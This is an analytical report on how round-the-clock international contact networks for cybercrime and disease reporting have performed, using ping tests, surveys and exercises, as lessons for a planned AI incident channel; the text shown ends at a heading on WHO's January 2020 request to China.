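# How well round-the-clock international contact networks have worked, and what AI incident channels should copy

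## What a round-the-clock contact network is, and how its performance is known

A round-the-clock contact network, or 24/7 network, is a set of government offices in different countries that share a directory and have agreed to answer one another's urgent messages at any hour. Each office is its country's contact point. Police and prosecutors have used such networks against cybercrime since 1998, and health authorities have used one to report outbreaks since 2007. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Such a channel can fail because a phone number is out of date, or because the officer who answers has no power to act. Designers of AI incident channels can draw on decades of experience with such failures to judge how well the older networks have worked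 and which of their parts are worth copying.

### One message, step by step

Suppose investigators find, on a Saturday night, that an intruder has routed an attack through a rented server abroad. The logs on that server may be gone by Monday. The investigators have no power over the company that owns it. Mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state obtains evidence from another, is too slow for data that someone can erase with a few keystrokes. So they ask their own country's contact point to send a preservation request, which asks the other country to have the data kept intact but not yet handed over.

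The contact point drafts the request. Under Article 29 of the Budapest Convention, the main cybercrime treaty in force, the request must state which authority wants the data, the offence and a summary of the facts, the data to be preserved and their link to the offence, any information about who holds them, why preservation is necessary, and that a request for mutual legal assistance will follow. The contact point then looks up the other country in the network's directory, which gives the foreign office's name, means of communication, hours, languages and any special instructions. A secretariat keeps the directory up to date, and usually also tests the network and arranges meetings of its members.

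A duty officer in the other country receives the message, and on a Saturday night that officer may not be a cybercrime specialist. Calls to Norway went to a general police desk, which then rang someone in the high-tech crime division, while the United States kept an attorney on call, according to the Council of Europe's *The functioning of 24/7 points of contact for cybercrime* (2009). The acknowledgement time is the time from sending the message to the first human reply, even if that reply is only "received".

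The duty officer then checks that the request is complete and finds the competent authority, whoever has the legal power to order the company to keep its logs. In some countries the contact point has that power itself, while in others a prosecutor or judge must approve the order. Once the company has preserved the logs, the contact point writes back to confirm. The action time is the time from the first message to this confirmation. Under Article 29, preservation lasts at least sixty days, which gives the requesting country time to prepare its formal request. In almost all cases, the logs cross the border only after that request is granted.

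A contact network of this type therefore gains time, while a slower procedure delivers the evidence. A fast acknowledgement is a weak sign of fast action, because an incomplete request, an absent judge or an uncooperative company can stop the process after the first reply.

### The cybercrime networks

In November 1997 the justice and interior ministers of the G8, a group of large industrial countries that then included Russia, agreed on principles for fighting high-tech crime. A network of contact points followed in March 1998, mainly to preserve data held abroad. France, Italy and the United States were among the first to name an office. Countries outside the group soon joined, and by 2008 the network had about 50 members. It became the G7 network when Russia was removed from the group in 2014. According to the Council of Europe's *2024 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2024),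 the network had 101 members by October 2024, and the US Department of Justice managed it.

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, took the G8 model and wrote it into a treaty. Its Convention on Cybercrime opened for signature in Budapest in 2001 and came into force in 2004, and countries outside Europe can join. Article 35 obliges each Party to name a contact point that is available 24 hours a day, seven days a week, to give "immediate assistance" in investigations of computer crime or in the collection of electronic evidence for any crime. The office must either carry out the following tasks or get someone else to do so:

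- give technical advice;
- have data preserved;
- collect evidence, provide legal information and locate suspects.

The contact point must also be able to communicate quickly with its counterparts and coordinate quickly with whoever handles mutual legal assistance and extradition at home. Each Party must supply trained and equipped staff. Eurojust's *24/7 Points of Contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2024), a guide from the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, describes the Convention's network as the only one whose members are legally obliged to provide a 24/7 service for cybercrime and electronic evidence. Article 35 uses the words "immediate" and "expedited" but sets no limit in hours, so a contact point that takes two days to answer has not exceeded any stated limit.

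The treaty's Second Additional Protocol opened for signature in May 2022. It lets contact points in the states that join it ask one another for emergency help in obtaining stored data from a service provider, without a mutual legal assistance request.

Membership has grown steadily since December 2008, when 22 of the 23 Parties had a contact point. In November 2025, the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025) counted contact points in 81 Parties, 13 of which had more than one. Police forces run 68 of these contact points and prosecution services run 19. The rest are in security services, justice ministries and cybersecurity agencies.

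INTERPOL, the international police organisation, runs a parallel network of national reference points, which served more than 110 countries in 2008. The networks overlap a good deal, so adding their membership figures together would count many offices two or three times. Norway's contact point, for example, served the G8, the Council of Europe and INTERPOL, and Portugal has a similar arrangement. The G8 and the Council of Europe agreed early on to merge their lists to stop networks from multiplying. The combined list held about 60 contact points in December 2008, but the two networks still had separate managers in 2024.

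A fourth cybercrime network is planned but not yet operating. Article 41 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime provides for contact points much like those of Article 35 of the Budapest Convention. The United Nations has called this the first global 24/7 network, which is generous given that the G7 network already has 101 members, but the UN treaty is open to every state. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. On 4 December 2026, Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026) reported 96 signatories and three of the 40 ratifications the treaty needs to take effect. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam ratified it between February and April 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. China signed the UN treaty on the first day, but the United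 States has not signed it. The United States belongs to the Budapest network, while China does not appear on the Council of Europe's list of members. Neither treaty therefore gives the two countries a shared set of cybercrime contact points.

### The health network

The International Health Regulations (IHR), administered by the World Health Organization (WHO), are a binding agreement between 196 States Parties on the international spread of disease. Article 4 requires each state to designate a National Focal Point, and WHO's *National IHR Focal Points* stresses that this means an office, not an individual. The office must be accessible at all times, and the state must confirm the office's contact details by 31 March every year.

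The cybercrime networks connect national offices directly to each other. In the health network, each National Focal Point communicates mostly with WHO, which has a contact point in each of its six regional offices. A password-protected WHO website lists every focal point's contact details, so countries can also call each other, and they increasingly do. Within its own country, the focal point passes WHO's advice to the relevant ministries and gathers information from them.

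Article 6 requires a state to formally notify WHO, through its focal point, of an event that may endanger other countries. The state assesses the event against criteria annexed to the Regulations and must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. The deadline doesn't depend on when the first case occurred, so a government that takes three weeks to assess an outbreak can still meet it. Article 10 applies when WHO hears about an outbreak from another source, such as a newspaper or another government. WHO then sends the state a verification request, and the state has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge it, and to pass on whatever public health information is available. The amendments that member states adopted in 2024 did not change the focal point's functions.

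Health law is thus more exact about time than the Budapest Convention. It also creates a more awkward duty, because a National Focal Point has to report bad news about its own country without being asked, and the country may lose trade and tourism as a result, whereas a cybercrime contact point mostly handles requests for help with someone else's investigation. An agreement to report AI incidents would put governments in much the same position as health law does.

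### Four bodies of evidence

Most of what outsiders can learn about the performance of these networks comes from two sets of tests and two questionnaires.

The Council of Europe's secretariat runs ping tests, in which it sends a message to every contact point and times the replies. Eurojust says the tests take place twice a year. Detailed results are public for 7 June 2023, in the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2023), and for 19 February 2024, in its 2024 presentation of the same title. The June 2023 test was meant to check whether members were available for requests in real time and whether the listed email addresses and phone numbers worked, according to the Council of Europe's *2023 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2023). Both rounds covered 68 Parties. This near-complete coverage is a great strength because a country that ignores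 the message is counted in the results instead of dropping out of the sample.

The tests measure only how long Parties take to acknowledge a message. The secretariat publishes the number of Parties that had answered within 15 minutes, 30 minutes, an hour and so on. The tests took place on a Wednesday and a Monday, but the slides do not give the hour or indicate whether members expected the message. Members range from Chile to Tonga, so it is always night for some of them, but without the hour and a breakdown by country, nobody outside the secretariat can tell whether a reply came at night or during office hours. Twelve Parties had more than one contact point, and because the totals count Parties, a prompt reply from one contact point may hide another's failure to reply.

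The report of the October 2024 meeting incorrectly states that every country answered the June 2023 test within 30 hours. The last reply to that test took more than three days, and the 30-hour figure fits the February 2024 test. The slides that the secretariat presented in the months after each test are the safer source.

The oldest of the four sources gives the most detail on how the cybercrime offices work internally. In October 2008 the Council of Europe sent out a questionnaire on staffing, legal powers, the number of requests and the time they took. Fourteen contact points replied, from 13 Parties to the Convention and Spain. Officials supplemented the answers with a workshop in Ohrid that November and with 23 countries' replies to a separate questionnaire on mutual legal assistance. The resulting paper rightly calls its basis "somewhat limited". Fourteen is less than a quarter of the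 offices then in the combined directory, and every respondent except the United States was a member state of the Council of Europe. The answers were also self-reported, and they date from a period when the recommended equipment included fax machines and BlackBerries. The findings are still useful on matters that change slowly, such as what each office has the power to order, but they are a poor guide to current request volumes or response times.

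In health, Packer, Halabi and colleagues invited all 196 National Focal Points to answer 56 questions in October and November 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic (*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*). They offered the survey in six languages and based it partly on 25 earlier interviews. They received 121 responses (62 per cent), 105 of them complete. Each office chose who would answer, alone or as a group. Nearly half of the responses came from Europe and Africa.

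The researchers warn that those who answered may differ from those who did not, and that respondents may have given the answers they thought were expected. Both problems probably make the network look better than it is, since an office that leaves several reminders unanswered may also be hard to reach in an emergency. WHO paid for the study and one of the researchers worked in its secretariat for the Regulations, which might have discouraged complaints about WHO, although the responses were anonymous. So when a third of respondents admit to a weakness, the true share is more likely to be higher than lower.

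Exercise Crystal relies on observation instead of self-description. WHO's Regional Office for the Western Pacific has run this simulation every year since 2008 except 2009, when a real influenza pandemic kept the focal points busy. That makes 16 exercises up to 2024. Staff present an invented event, most often an outbreak of a respiratory virus, though the 2018 scenario involved a deliberately released bacterium and the 2023 one a radiological accident or attack. They then record whether each participant

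- can be contacted by email and by telephone;
- joins a telephone or video conference;
- notifies WHO of the event;
- supplies information for an alert to other countries;
- contacts other parts of its own government.

This goes further than a ping test, because participants have a task to complete. But they take part by invitation and know that an exercise is under way. On average 78 per cent of those invited took part, and only 14 of 37 countries and areas did so in 2019, when several were fighting measles. The pool of invited countries also grew, from 27 States Parties in most of the early years to all 37 countries and areas from 2016, so a trend across the whole period partly reflects different participants. Staff counted a focal point as reachable if they got through on alternative contact details, which makes the scores higher than if they had tested the directory alone. The results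 also cover only one region. Even so, where Crystal and the 2019 survey address the same question, such as whether someone answers the telephone, Crystal deserves more weight because its results come from actual calls.

None of these sources follows real incidents through to their outcome, and no published study appears to have measured whether faster contact reduced harm, in cybercrime or in health. Measuring this would require comparable incidents with quick and slow contact, and a record of the losses or infections in each. The networks offer success stories instead. At the 2023 meeting in The Hague, for example, Serbian officials described an investment fraud case that began with a request from Germany's contact point and ended with 16 arrests in three countries and the closure of four call centres. The request evidently mattered, but nobody can tell from the case whether a letter through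 ordinary channels two weeks later would have led to the same arrests.

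## Can the contact point be reached?

In the two ping tests with public figures, more than half of the cybercrime contact points answered a test message within an hour on an ordinary weekday, and roughly one in ten took longer than a day. The June 2023 counts below come from slides that the Council of Europe presented that month, and the average times for that test come from its report on its October meeting. The February 2024 figures come from its June 2024 slides. Each average covers only the Parties that had replied by that point.

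| Time since the message | Parties that had replied, 7 June 2023 | Their average time | Parties that had replied, 19 February 2024 | Their average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 of 68 | 6 min | 24 of 68 | 9 min |
| 30 minutes | 35 | 11 min | 32 | 12 min |
| 1 hour | 42 | 17 min | 38 | 17 min |
| 12 hours | 59 | 1 h 11 min | 60 | 2 h 20 min |
| 24 hours | 61 | 1 h 37 min | 62 | 2 h 44 min |
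| 30 hours | not published | not published | 68 | 4 h 50 min |
| 48 hours | 65 | not published | | |
| 3 days | 67 | not published | | |
| 6 days | 68 | not published | | |

About a third of the Parties replied within 15 minutes in both tests. The median Party replied in less than 30 minutes in 2023 and in 30 to 60 minutes in 2024.

The results differ more after the first hour. In 2023, 17 Parties replied between one and twelve hours after the message, and the published averages imply a mean of almost three and a half hours. In 2024, 22 Parties replied in that window, with a mean of nearly six hours. However, the last reply came sooner in 2024, within 30 hours compared with more than three days in 2023.

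Two tests are too few to show a trend, and the time of day they were sent could explain much of the difference. About two thirds of the members are European, so most members are at work when a message goes out from Strasbourg at ten in the morning and at home when one goes out at seven in the evening.

### The slow tail

The average for all 68 Parties in February 2024 was 4 hours 50 minutes. Without the last six it was 2 hours 44 minutes. These two figures are enough to work out how long the last six took:

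- 62 Parties × 164 minutes = 10,168 minutes of waiting in total;
- 68 Parties × 290 minutes = 19,720 minutes;
- the last six therefore took 9,552 minutes between them, or 1,592 minutes each.

That is about 26.5 hours. Six Parties, fewer than one in ten, accounted for almost half of the total waiting time in the test. The average of 4 hours 50 minutes is an equally poor description of these six and of the 38 Parties that replied within an hour.

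The averages for June 2023 make the network look better still, because they include only the 61 Parties that replied within a day. The published average is 1 hour 37 minutes. For all 68 Parties, it would have been about 5 hours 20 minutes if each of the other seven had replied at the earliest time its row in the table allows, and about 8 hours 30 minutes if each had replied at the latest.

Slow replies matter because an investigator needs an answer from one particular country, or from several at once. If an attack runs through servers in three randomly chosen member countries, the chance that all three contact points reply within an hour is about one in six, based on the February 2024 figures. The chance that at least one still hasn't replied after a day is about one in four. Real cases may go better, since requests cluster on a few busy countries whose offices are probably among the quicker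 ones, but this is a guess because the Council of Europe publishes no results by country. On a line between only two governments, like the one that China and the United States have agreed on for AI incidents, each government depends on a single office at the other end to reply.

### What a quick reply is worth

A ping test measures how quickly a contact point acknowledges a message but not how quickly it acts on a request, which can take much longer. In the Council of Europe's 2008 questionnaire, Hungary's contact point reported that it could answer some requests in ten minutes, but that those it had to forward took up to two months.

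A slow acknowledgement does rule out fast action. Suppose the investigators write at ten on Saturday night about logs that may be gone by Monday. If the foreign contact point is as slow as the last six to reply in February 2024, its first reply arrives at about half past midnight on Monday, before anyone there has checked the request or looked for a judge.

Even that assumes the office is no slower at weekends. Both ping tests fell on weekdays, so they don't show whether this is true. The 2008 answers suggest that the day of the week could matter a good deal, because "available 24/7" meant different things in different countries. Hungary's office closed at 1.30 p.m. on Fridays, but a police duty service took over, and the Netherlands kept someone on call. Romania relied on its chief prosecutor being able to receive mail at any time. Spain reported that "email requests are received at any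 time of the day", which could be true even if no one was reading them.

Advance notice would also speed up replies, and the Council of Europe has neither confirmed nor ruled out that offices received it. Some offices replied late, which suggests they were not expecting the message. This is weak evidence against advance notice, because an office with a dead email address would have missed the warning too.

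The tests indicate that every Party eventually replies and that more than half do so within an hour on a working day. The Council of Europe's web page on the network makes a stronger claim, listing as a benefit that "the contact points are available 24/7". The secretariat concluded in June 2023 that almost all contact points respond "within a reasonable timeframe", but it did not define "reasonable". A reply on the second day is hard to reconcile with the treaty's "immediate assistance".

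### Email and telephone

None of the published figures for the cybercrime network separate contact by email from contact by telephone. The June 2023 test was meant to cover both, but the Council of Europe's 2024 meeting report mentions only email addresses.

In Exercise Crystal, WHO's annual simulation in the Western Pacific, exercise staff reached an average of 99 per cent of participating countries and areas by email between 2008 and 2024, but only 64 per cent by telephone. In 2024 they reached 21 of 35 by telephone.

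The email result is less impressive than it looks. Participants carry out much of the exercise by email, so an office that could not receive email could hardly take part. The figure also has no time limit. Staff counted a participant as reached if the email contact succeeded at any point during the exercise, so an office that opened the message after four hours counted the same as one that answered in four minutes.

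The telephone result is more informative, and it is worse when the countries that did not take part are included. The table covers the years in which WHO invited all 37 countries and areas in the region, except 2019, which has no telephone result.

| Year | Took part | Joined a conference call | Reached by telephone | Share of participants | Share of all 37 invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 28 | 8 | 8 | 29% | 22% |
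| 2017 | 30 | 18 | 26 | 87% | 70% |
| 2018 | 30 | 20 | 25 | 83% | 68% |
| 2020 | 27 | 17 | 20 | 74% | 54% |
| 2021 | 27 | 23 | 17 | 63% | 46% |
| 2022 | 24 | 23 | 12 | 50% | 32% |
| 2023 | 33 | 31 | 20 | 61% | 54% |
| 2024 | 35 | 35 | 21 | 60% | 57% |

The last column is a minimum, because countries that did not take part might still have been reachable. In 2022, 13 of the 37 did not take part. If all 13 had taken part and answered, the share would have been 68 per cent instead of 32. In 2024 only two were missing, so the true share was between 57 and 62 per cent. That makes the 2024 figure the most reliable in the table, and it is a poor result for offices that have had a legal duty to be accessible at all times since 2007.

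All 35 participants in 2024 joined a telephone or video conference at the start or end of the exercise, yet staff could reach only 21 of them by phone. The other 14 offices evidently had people at work who knew that an exercise was under way, so wrong numbers, switchboards and unattended desk phones are likelier explanations than a lack of staff. The increase from 8 of 28 participants reached by phone in 2016 to 26 of 30 in 2017 also suggests this, since an office rarely changes its staffing that fast but can correct a phone number in minutes. However, nobody has published an explanation of the increase, and by 2022 half of the participants were again unreachable by phone.

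Focal points take a more favourable view of their own accessibility. In the 2019 survey by Packer and colleagues, a little over 10 per cent of respondents reported that their country had no system to keep the focal point accessible at all times for urgent messages from WHO. About 17 per cent lacked adequate information technology for their communication duties. The survey was global and Crystal covers one region, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a country can have a formal system and fail to answer the telephone. Only 4 per cent of respondents did not know how to contact WHO, which suggests that focal points can reach WHO more easily than WHO can reach them.

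The telephone's weakness is a serious problem for urgent messages because email is a poor substitute. A caller who gets no answer knows within a minute to try another number, but the sender of an unanswered email cannot tell whether the address no longer works, the message went to spam or the duty officer is asleep. The inbox is probably also fuller than usual in a real emergency. Some cybercrime contact points complained in 2008 that nobody confirmed receipt of the requests they had emailed. At the October 2024 meeting, the moderator was still urging members to acknowledge requests promptly.

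### How directories go out of date

Officers change jobs and ministries reorganise without anyone abroad noticing. If a contact point receives only a handful of requests a year, a wrong number can stay in the directory for months before anyone dials it. In tests described in the 2009 Council of Europe paper, emails to a number of listed contact points bounced. Some offices had given personal webmail accounts. One body did not know that its government had declared it the contact point when ratifying the Convention.

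The paper recommended that each country list two official email addresses, one for the office and one for a named person. The office address keeps working when staff change, and the named person's address makes it easier to build a working relationship. The Dutch representative similarly advised members to name a unit instead of a staff member as their contact point, according to the Council of Europe's *2021 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2021). Cabo Verde's representative told the same meeting that the country's contact point was one person.

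Corrections also have to reach everyone who uses the directory. The secretariat sent out five updated versions in the year to November 2021, with the changes highlighted at members' request. According to the Council of Europe's *2022 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2022), updates still went out only as Word files, so each new version left old copies in dozens of offices. Several members asked for a searchable database. Between February and April 2025, the secretariat enrolled all members on CYBOX, a restricted online platform with an area for the directory, according to the Council of Europe's slides from June 2025.

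A single online copy removes the problem of old files, but it cannot correct an entry that a government has failed to update. The February 2024 test gives some idea of how common such entries are. The secretariat used the test to share new contact details for Sweden, Lithuania, Poland and Ghana, and Andorra, Argentina, Brazil, France, Norway and North Macedonia reported changes while it was under way. These ten countries made up 15 per cent of the 68 Parties, and the test took place only two months after the secretariat had planned to release a new edition. Some of the ten may still have been reachable, since a country may have changed only one of several numbers. Even so, the corrections may have been the most useful result of the test, because each one could save an investigator from calling a number that no longer works.

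Some entries change more than once. Italy, Peru and the Philippines appear both in the updates reported in June 2024 and in those listed in *Capacity building* (Spiridon, 2026), a presentation by the head of the Council of Europe's cybercrime office in Bucharest. The analysts of Exercise Crystal recommend checking health focal points at least once a year, but a yearly check would catch such changes months late.

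Governments can be slow to supply contact details even when asked. In June 2023 the Cybercrime Convention Committee, which represents the Parties to the Budapest Convention, requested a companion directory of the authorities that handle mutual legal assistance and extradition. The Council of Europe reported that 55 of 76 Parties had sent in their details by December 2024. Some had left out an email address, and some had named different authorities from those in their official declarations. Eight Parties had still sent nothing in June 2025.

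### Tests since 2024

There is no published result for any ping test after February 2024. The secretariat's presentations to the committee in December 2024, June and November 2025, and June 2026 list changes to the directory but mention no test. The Council of Europe's *Ninth annual meeting of the Network of 24/7 points of contact* (2025) and the decisions of the committee's June 2026 session, the latest with a public report, do not mention one either. Eurojust describes the tests as twice-yearly, so the secretariat may have kept testing without publishing the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the move to CYBOX has made contact points easier to reach.

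Funding may also become a problem. The committee relies on voluntary contributions, and the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026) warns that the project supporting the committee's work will run out of money by January 2027. That project has also helped to pay for the network's annual meetings.

The network has meanwhile grown from 68 Parties with contact points to 81. The 13 additions include Cameroon, Ecuador and Kiribati, which set up their contact points with help from the Council of Europe. No published test has covered any of the 13.

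## How long a useful reply takes

Most of the cybercrime contact points that gave figures in 2008 could get data preserved within hours or days, but obtaining that data for use as evidence usually took six months or more. In health, governments have 24 hours to report a dangerous event once they have assessed it. More than a quarter of the health contact points, called National Focal Points, said in 2019 that they usually took 48 hours or more.

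### Preserve first, ask for the evidence later

The Budapest Convention separates requests to preserve foreign data from requests to hand it over because the two place very different demands on the country that receives them. A company can preserve its logs without disclosing anything, so the country can agree quickly and with few questions. Handing the logs over gives a foreign police force someone's private data, so a judge or ministry will usually want to review the case first.

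Article 29 limits the grounds for refusing a preservation request. A country can't normally refuse because the conduct would be legal on its own territory, although it may reserve the right to do so for offences that the Convention doesn't define. It can also refuse if it considers the offence political, or if it believes that helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or "other essential interests", a term that can be interpreted broadly.

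The other country must keep the data for sixty days. If the formal request arrives within that time, the country must keep the data intact until it decides on the request, even if the procedure takes eight months.

According to the Council of Europe's 2009 paper, investigators sometimes followed a preservation request with a formal request very late or not at all. The contact point had then asked a company to keep data for no purpose, and worried that the company would be less helpful the next time.

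Article 30 covers attacks that pass through several countries. Suppose the preserved logs show that the intruder reached the rented server through a provider in a third country. The country holding the logs must promptly disclose enough traffic data to identify that provider and the route. The investigators can then send the third country a preservation request without waiting months for the first set of evidence.

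In 2008 contact points had very little experience with Article 30, and Lithuania's answers to the questionnaire show why that mattered. Replies to its formal requests took at least six months. When a reply contained connection records, the police often could not trace the internet addresses in them, because Lithuanian providers kept their customers' connection data for only six months and had already deleted what the police needed.

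### What the request must contain

An incomplete request can cost more time than a slow duty officer. Besides the items that Article 29 requires, the Council of Europe's draft checklist of 2009 asks for

- the case number and the sender's full contact details;
- the type of data, such as subscriber details, traffic records or the content of messages;
- the internet addresses, account names or log files concerned;
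- the date and time of the communication, in both local and universal time;
- the length of time for which the data should be preserved;
- any related investigations and preservation requests.

The time an internet address was used matters because providers often reassign addresses from one customer to another. A request that leaves out the time zone may lead to the wrong person.

The checklist's notes suggest phoning first to make sure someone will read the written request. The notes also include a request for contact points to state whether they monitor their email around the clock. This should be unnecessary, because the treaty promises 24/7 availability.

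Countries disagreed about how formal a request had to be. Some contact points could act on a telephone call, while others needed a minimum set of facts in any format. Several countries in central and south-eastern Europe, including Bulgaria, Croatia and Montenegro, wanted a signed and stamped document. As a compromise, the Council of Europe proposed a checklist instead of a common form, because a fixed form might have brought back the formality the network was meant to avoid.

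Formality alone doesn't explain slow replies. Norway required a signed letter on official letterhead and said it carried out preservation requests within one to three hours. Denmark asked only for a short description of the case and what was wanted, but estimated its reply time at one or two weeks. A letterhead requirement adds a few minutes if the sender knows about it in advance, but may delay the request by a weekend if the sender learns of it only after the first message is rejected.

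### Reply times in 2008

Ten contact points told the Council of Europe how long they took to answer requests and how long they waited for answers from abroad.

| Contact point | Time to answer a foreign request | Time spent waiting for a foreign answer |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1–3 hours for preservation, 1–3 days for access to stored data | A few hours for preservation, a few days for access |
| Netherlands | A few hours possible | A few hours possible |
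| France | A few hours to a few days | A few hours to a few days |
| United States | Immediately to several days | Minutes in an emergency, months if formal procedures apply |
| Romania | Usually the same day for preservation, about 2 weeks to identify a user | At least 2 weeks to identify a user, up to several months for other information |
| Bulgaria | A few days, or 24 hours in serious cases | 4 days for high-priority requests |
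| Spain | 1 day for its own information, usually under a week for other data | About 15 days |
| Italy | A few days to a few weeks, or the same day if very urgent | A few days to a month |
| Denmark | 1 or 2 weeks | 1 or 2 weeks |
| Hungary | 10 minutes to 2 months | 10 minutes to 2 months |

The ranges are wide partly because the offices were describing different tasks. The times given separately for preservation were short, at one to three hours in Norway and normally the same day in Romania. Hungary's ten minutes applied only to personal details or criminal records that its own staff could look up. An average of the ten answers would therefore mean very little.

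Five of the ten (Bulgaria, Italy, Romania, Spain and the United States) described their own replies as faster than those they received, and none described its own as slower. Some respondents may have overstated their speed. The slower offices may also not have returned the questionnaire, in which case the respondents really were quicker than their counterparts. Either way, the right-hand column is the better guide to what an investigator could expect, and more of its entries are in weeks than in hours.

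In the Saturday-night case, where the logs may be gone by Monday, Norway, the Netherlands and France could plausibly have helped in time, but Denmark's usual reply would have come too late. The Council of Europe still judged response times for preservation acceptable overall, which is fair for a fraud inquiry but generous for an attack in progress.

### The months after preservation

Formal assistance usually took six months or more in 2008, for several reasons. A request typically passed through ministries and prosecutors before it reached someone who could carry it out. France had declared that foreign judicial authorities must send their requests through diplomatic channels, even in urgent cases. The United States blamed the number of agencies involved and a "huge volume" of requests. German officials reported that judges and prosecutors without specialist knowledge were reluctant to issue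 search warrants, and Spanish officials said that opening a new investigation on another country's behalf took time. An overloaded ministry also had no obvious reason to put a cybercrime request ahead of a murder case.

The contact point can still shorten this step. The US office suggested using the network to find out which provider hosts an account and whether the account contains any records before anyone drafts the formal request. Learning within a day that there are no records may prevent a half-year wait for an empty file.

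In 2014 the Cybercrime Convention Committee found that responses to mutual legal assistance requests still normally took six to 24 months. It recommended giving contact points a stronger role in the procedure, and according to Eurojust, almost all Parties had taken some action on this by 2017.

The most recent evidence is a survey in Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), in which judges and prosecutors in the European Union named their three main problems in obtaining electronic evidence from other countries in 2024.

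| Problem | Requests to countries outside the EU | Requests within the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance takes too long | 73% | 38% |
| No timely reply in urgent cases | 38% | 25% |
| Replies are often partial | 37% | 29% |

These percentages measure how many respondents complained, so they can't show whether waits have become shorter. If the typical wait had fallen from twelve months to six since 2014, most respondents might still have named it as a main problem. The second row suggests that urgent cases are delayed too. The examples in that question included evidence at risk of deletion, which contact points exist to handle. The third row matters because even a fast reply may force investigators to start again if half the data is missing.

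### Going straight to the company

Many police officers now avoid the government-to-government route when they can. In a separate survey of EU law enforcement officers for the same SIRIUS report, 57 per cent said they most often sent requests directly to service providers, while 14 per cent said they most often used mutual legal assistance. The companies in the sample received 303,289 requests from EU authorities in 2024 and granted 76 per cent of them. They also received 28,608 emergency requests, 32 per cent more than in 2023.

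A company with a staffed online portal can evidently answer far more requests than a chain of ministries. But Google and Meta received 82 per cent of the requests, so the success rate mostly reflects their responses and is a poor guide to how a small server-rental firm would respond on a Saturday night. Most of this cooperation is also voluntary, and providers differ in what they will disclose and to whom.

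Under European Union rules that took effect on 18 August 2026, an authority in one member state can order a provider in another to preserve or produce data. Providers must respond within ten days in most cases and within eight hours in an emergency, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The EU's e-Evidence Package Takes Effect Today*. The rules also cover American companies that offer services in the EU.

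Eight hours to get the data is less time than some contact points take to acknowledge a request. The process is faster because it skips the foreign ministry and the foreign court, which the member states made possible by agreeing on common rules beforehand. Europol and Eurojust found little awareness of those rules among their intended users, and only 8 per cent of police respondents said they were very familiar with the new system.

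### The emergency procedures of the Second Additional Protocol

The Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol would give its members two faster routes in an emergency.

Under Article 9, a contact point that receives an emergency request helps get the data disclosed rather than only preserved. The requesting country can skip the slow second step of making a mutual legal assistance request.

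Article 10 keeps mutual legal assistance but speeds it up. A country may declare that it will accept emergency requests through its contact point, so the sender does not have to go through a ministry that may be closed for the weekend.

Both articles apply only to emergencies, which the Protocol defines as situations with a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. An attack that shuts down a hospital's intensive care unit would probably qualify, but the theft of a company's files would not, however large the loss. In a theft case, investigators would still have to request preservation first and then wait for the evidence.

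Neither route is open yet. The Protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force, and by October 2026 it had four, from 52 signatories, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*. Hungary ratified it in February 2026 and Costa Rica in April. Eurojust's president had looked forward to its introduction in August 2026, but it did not enter into force then. The United States, home to many of the largest providers, signed on the first day, in May 2022, but has not ratified, so it would not take part even if another country became the fifth to ratify.

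The Protocol will also be weaker than the EU's rules once it is in force. Europol and Eurojust point out that it has no comparable binding deadlines or means of enforcement. Article 9 removes a procedure, but it won't make slow contact points answer faster.

### The 24-hour rule in health

The 24-hour limit in the International Health Regulations starts when a government has assessed an event. Packer and colleagues asked National Focal Points how long they usually took to report an event after deciding it was notifiable. Of those who responded, 69 per cent said 24 to 48 hours and 28 per cent said 48 to 72 hours.

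Taken literally, this means almost nobody met the deadline. Some focal points in the first group may have, since the published wording, "within 24 to 48 hours", could include an office that took 20 hours. The second group missed it by its own account.

A day or two is still short compared with the months that mutual legal assistance takes. How long a government takes before timing begins matters more, but the survey provides little information on that. One focal point that had once failed to notify said that officials had applied the assessment criteria too late. About half of respondents said that uncertainty over how to report an event affected how promptly they notified, although 93 per cent considered themselves mostly or entirely familiar with their duties. Clearance by other ministries and fear of the consequences add to the delay.

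The first committee to review the Regulations also found signs that focal points were "not yet a timely source" of early information, and that some countries set a high threshold for notifying. The committee that examined the Ebola response later found that many focal points lacked the authority and resources to communicate urgently.

### Replies to WHO's questions

Governments also have 24 hours to answer a verification request from WHO. In WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the Director-General reported that delays in notification and verification had continued in 2023. The report does not give the number of late replies or how late they were, so outsiders cannot tell a government that answers on the second day from one that answers after a month.

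Counts are better for the Americas, where the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) acts as WHO's regional contact point. PAHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations* (2024) covers the year to mid-July 2024. Staff and software screened some 2.27 million articles and found 1,999 potential signals or other items worth following. PAHO asked governments to verify 35 of them and obtained verification for 31, or 89 per cent.

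That is a good result, and it fits with how easy the region's focal points are to reach. In June 2024 PAHO reached 33 of 35 by both telephone and email, a much better record than the Western Pacific's in Exercise Crystal. But the count has no time limit, so it shows that governments usually answer without showing whether they do so within a day. It is also unclear what happened to the other four requests.

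PAHO's figures also show how often WHO has to ask countries about events. PAHO assessed 169 events in the region that year. National authorities were the first source of information for 133 of them, 104 of those through the focal point. PAHO first learned of the other 36, about one in five, in some other way. For those, the speed of the first warning depended on journalists, other governments or WHO's own monitoring, so faster replies from the focal point would not have sped it up.

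### WHO's request to China in January 2020

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic shows how small a part of the total delay can arise in the channel itself.

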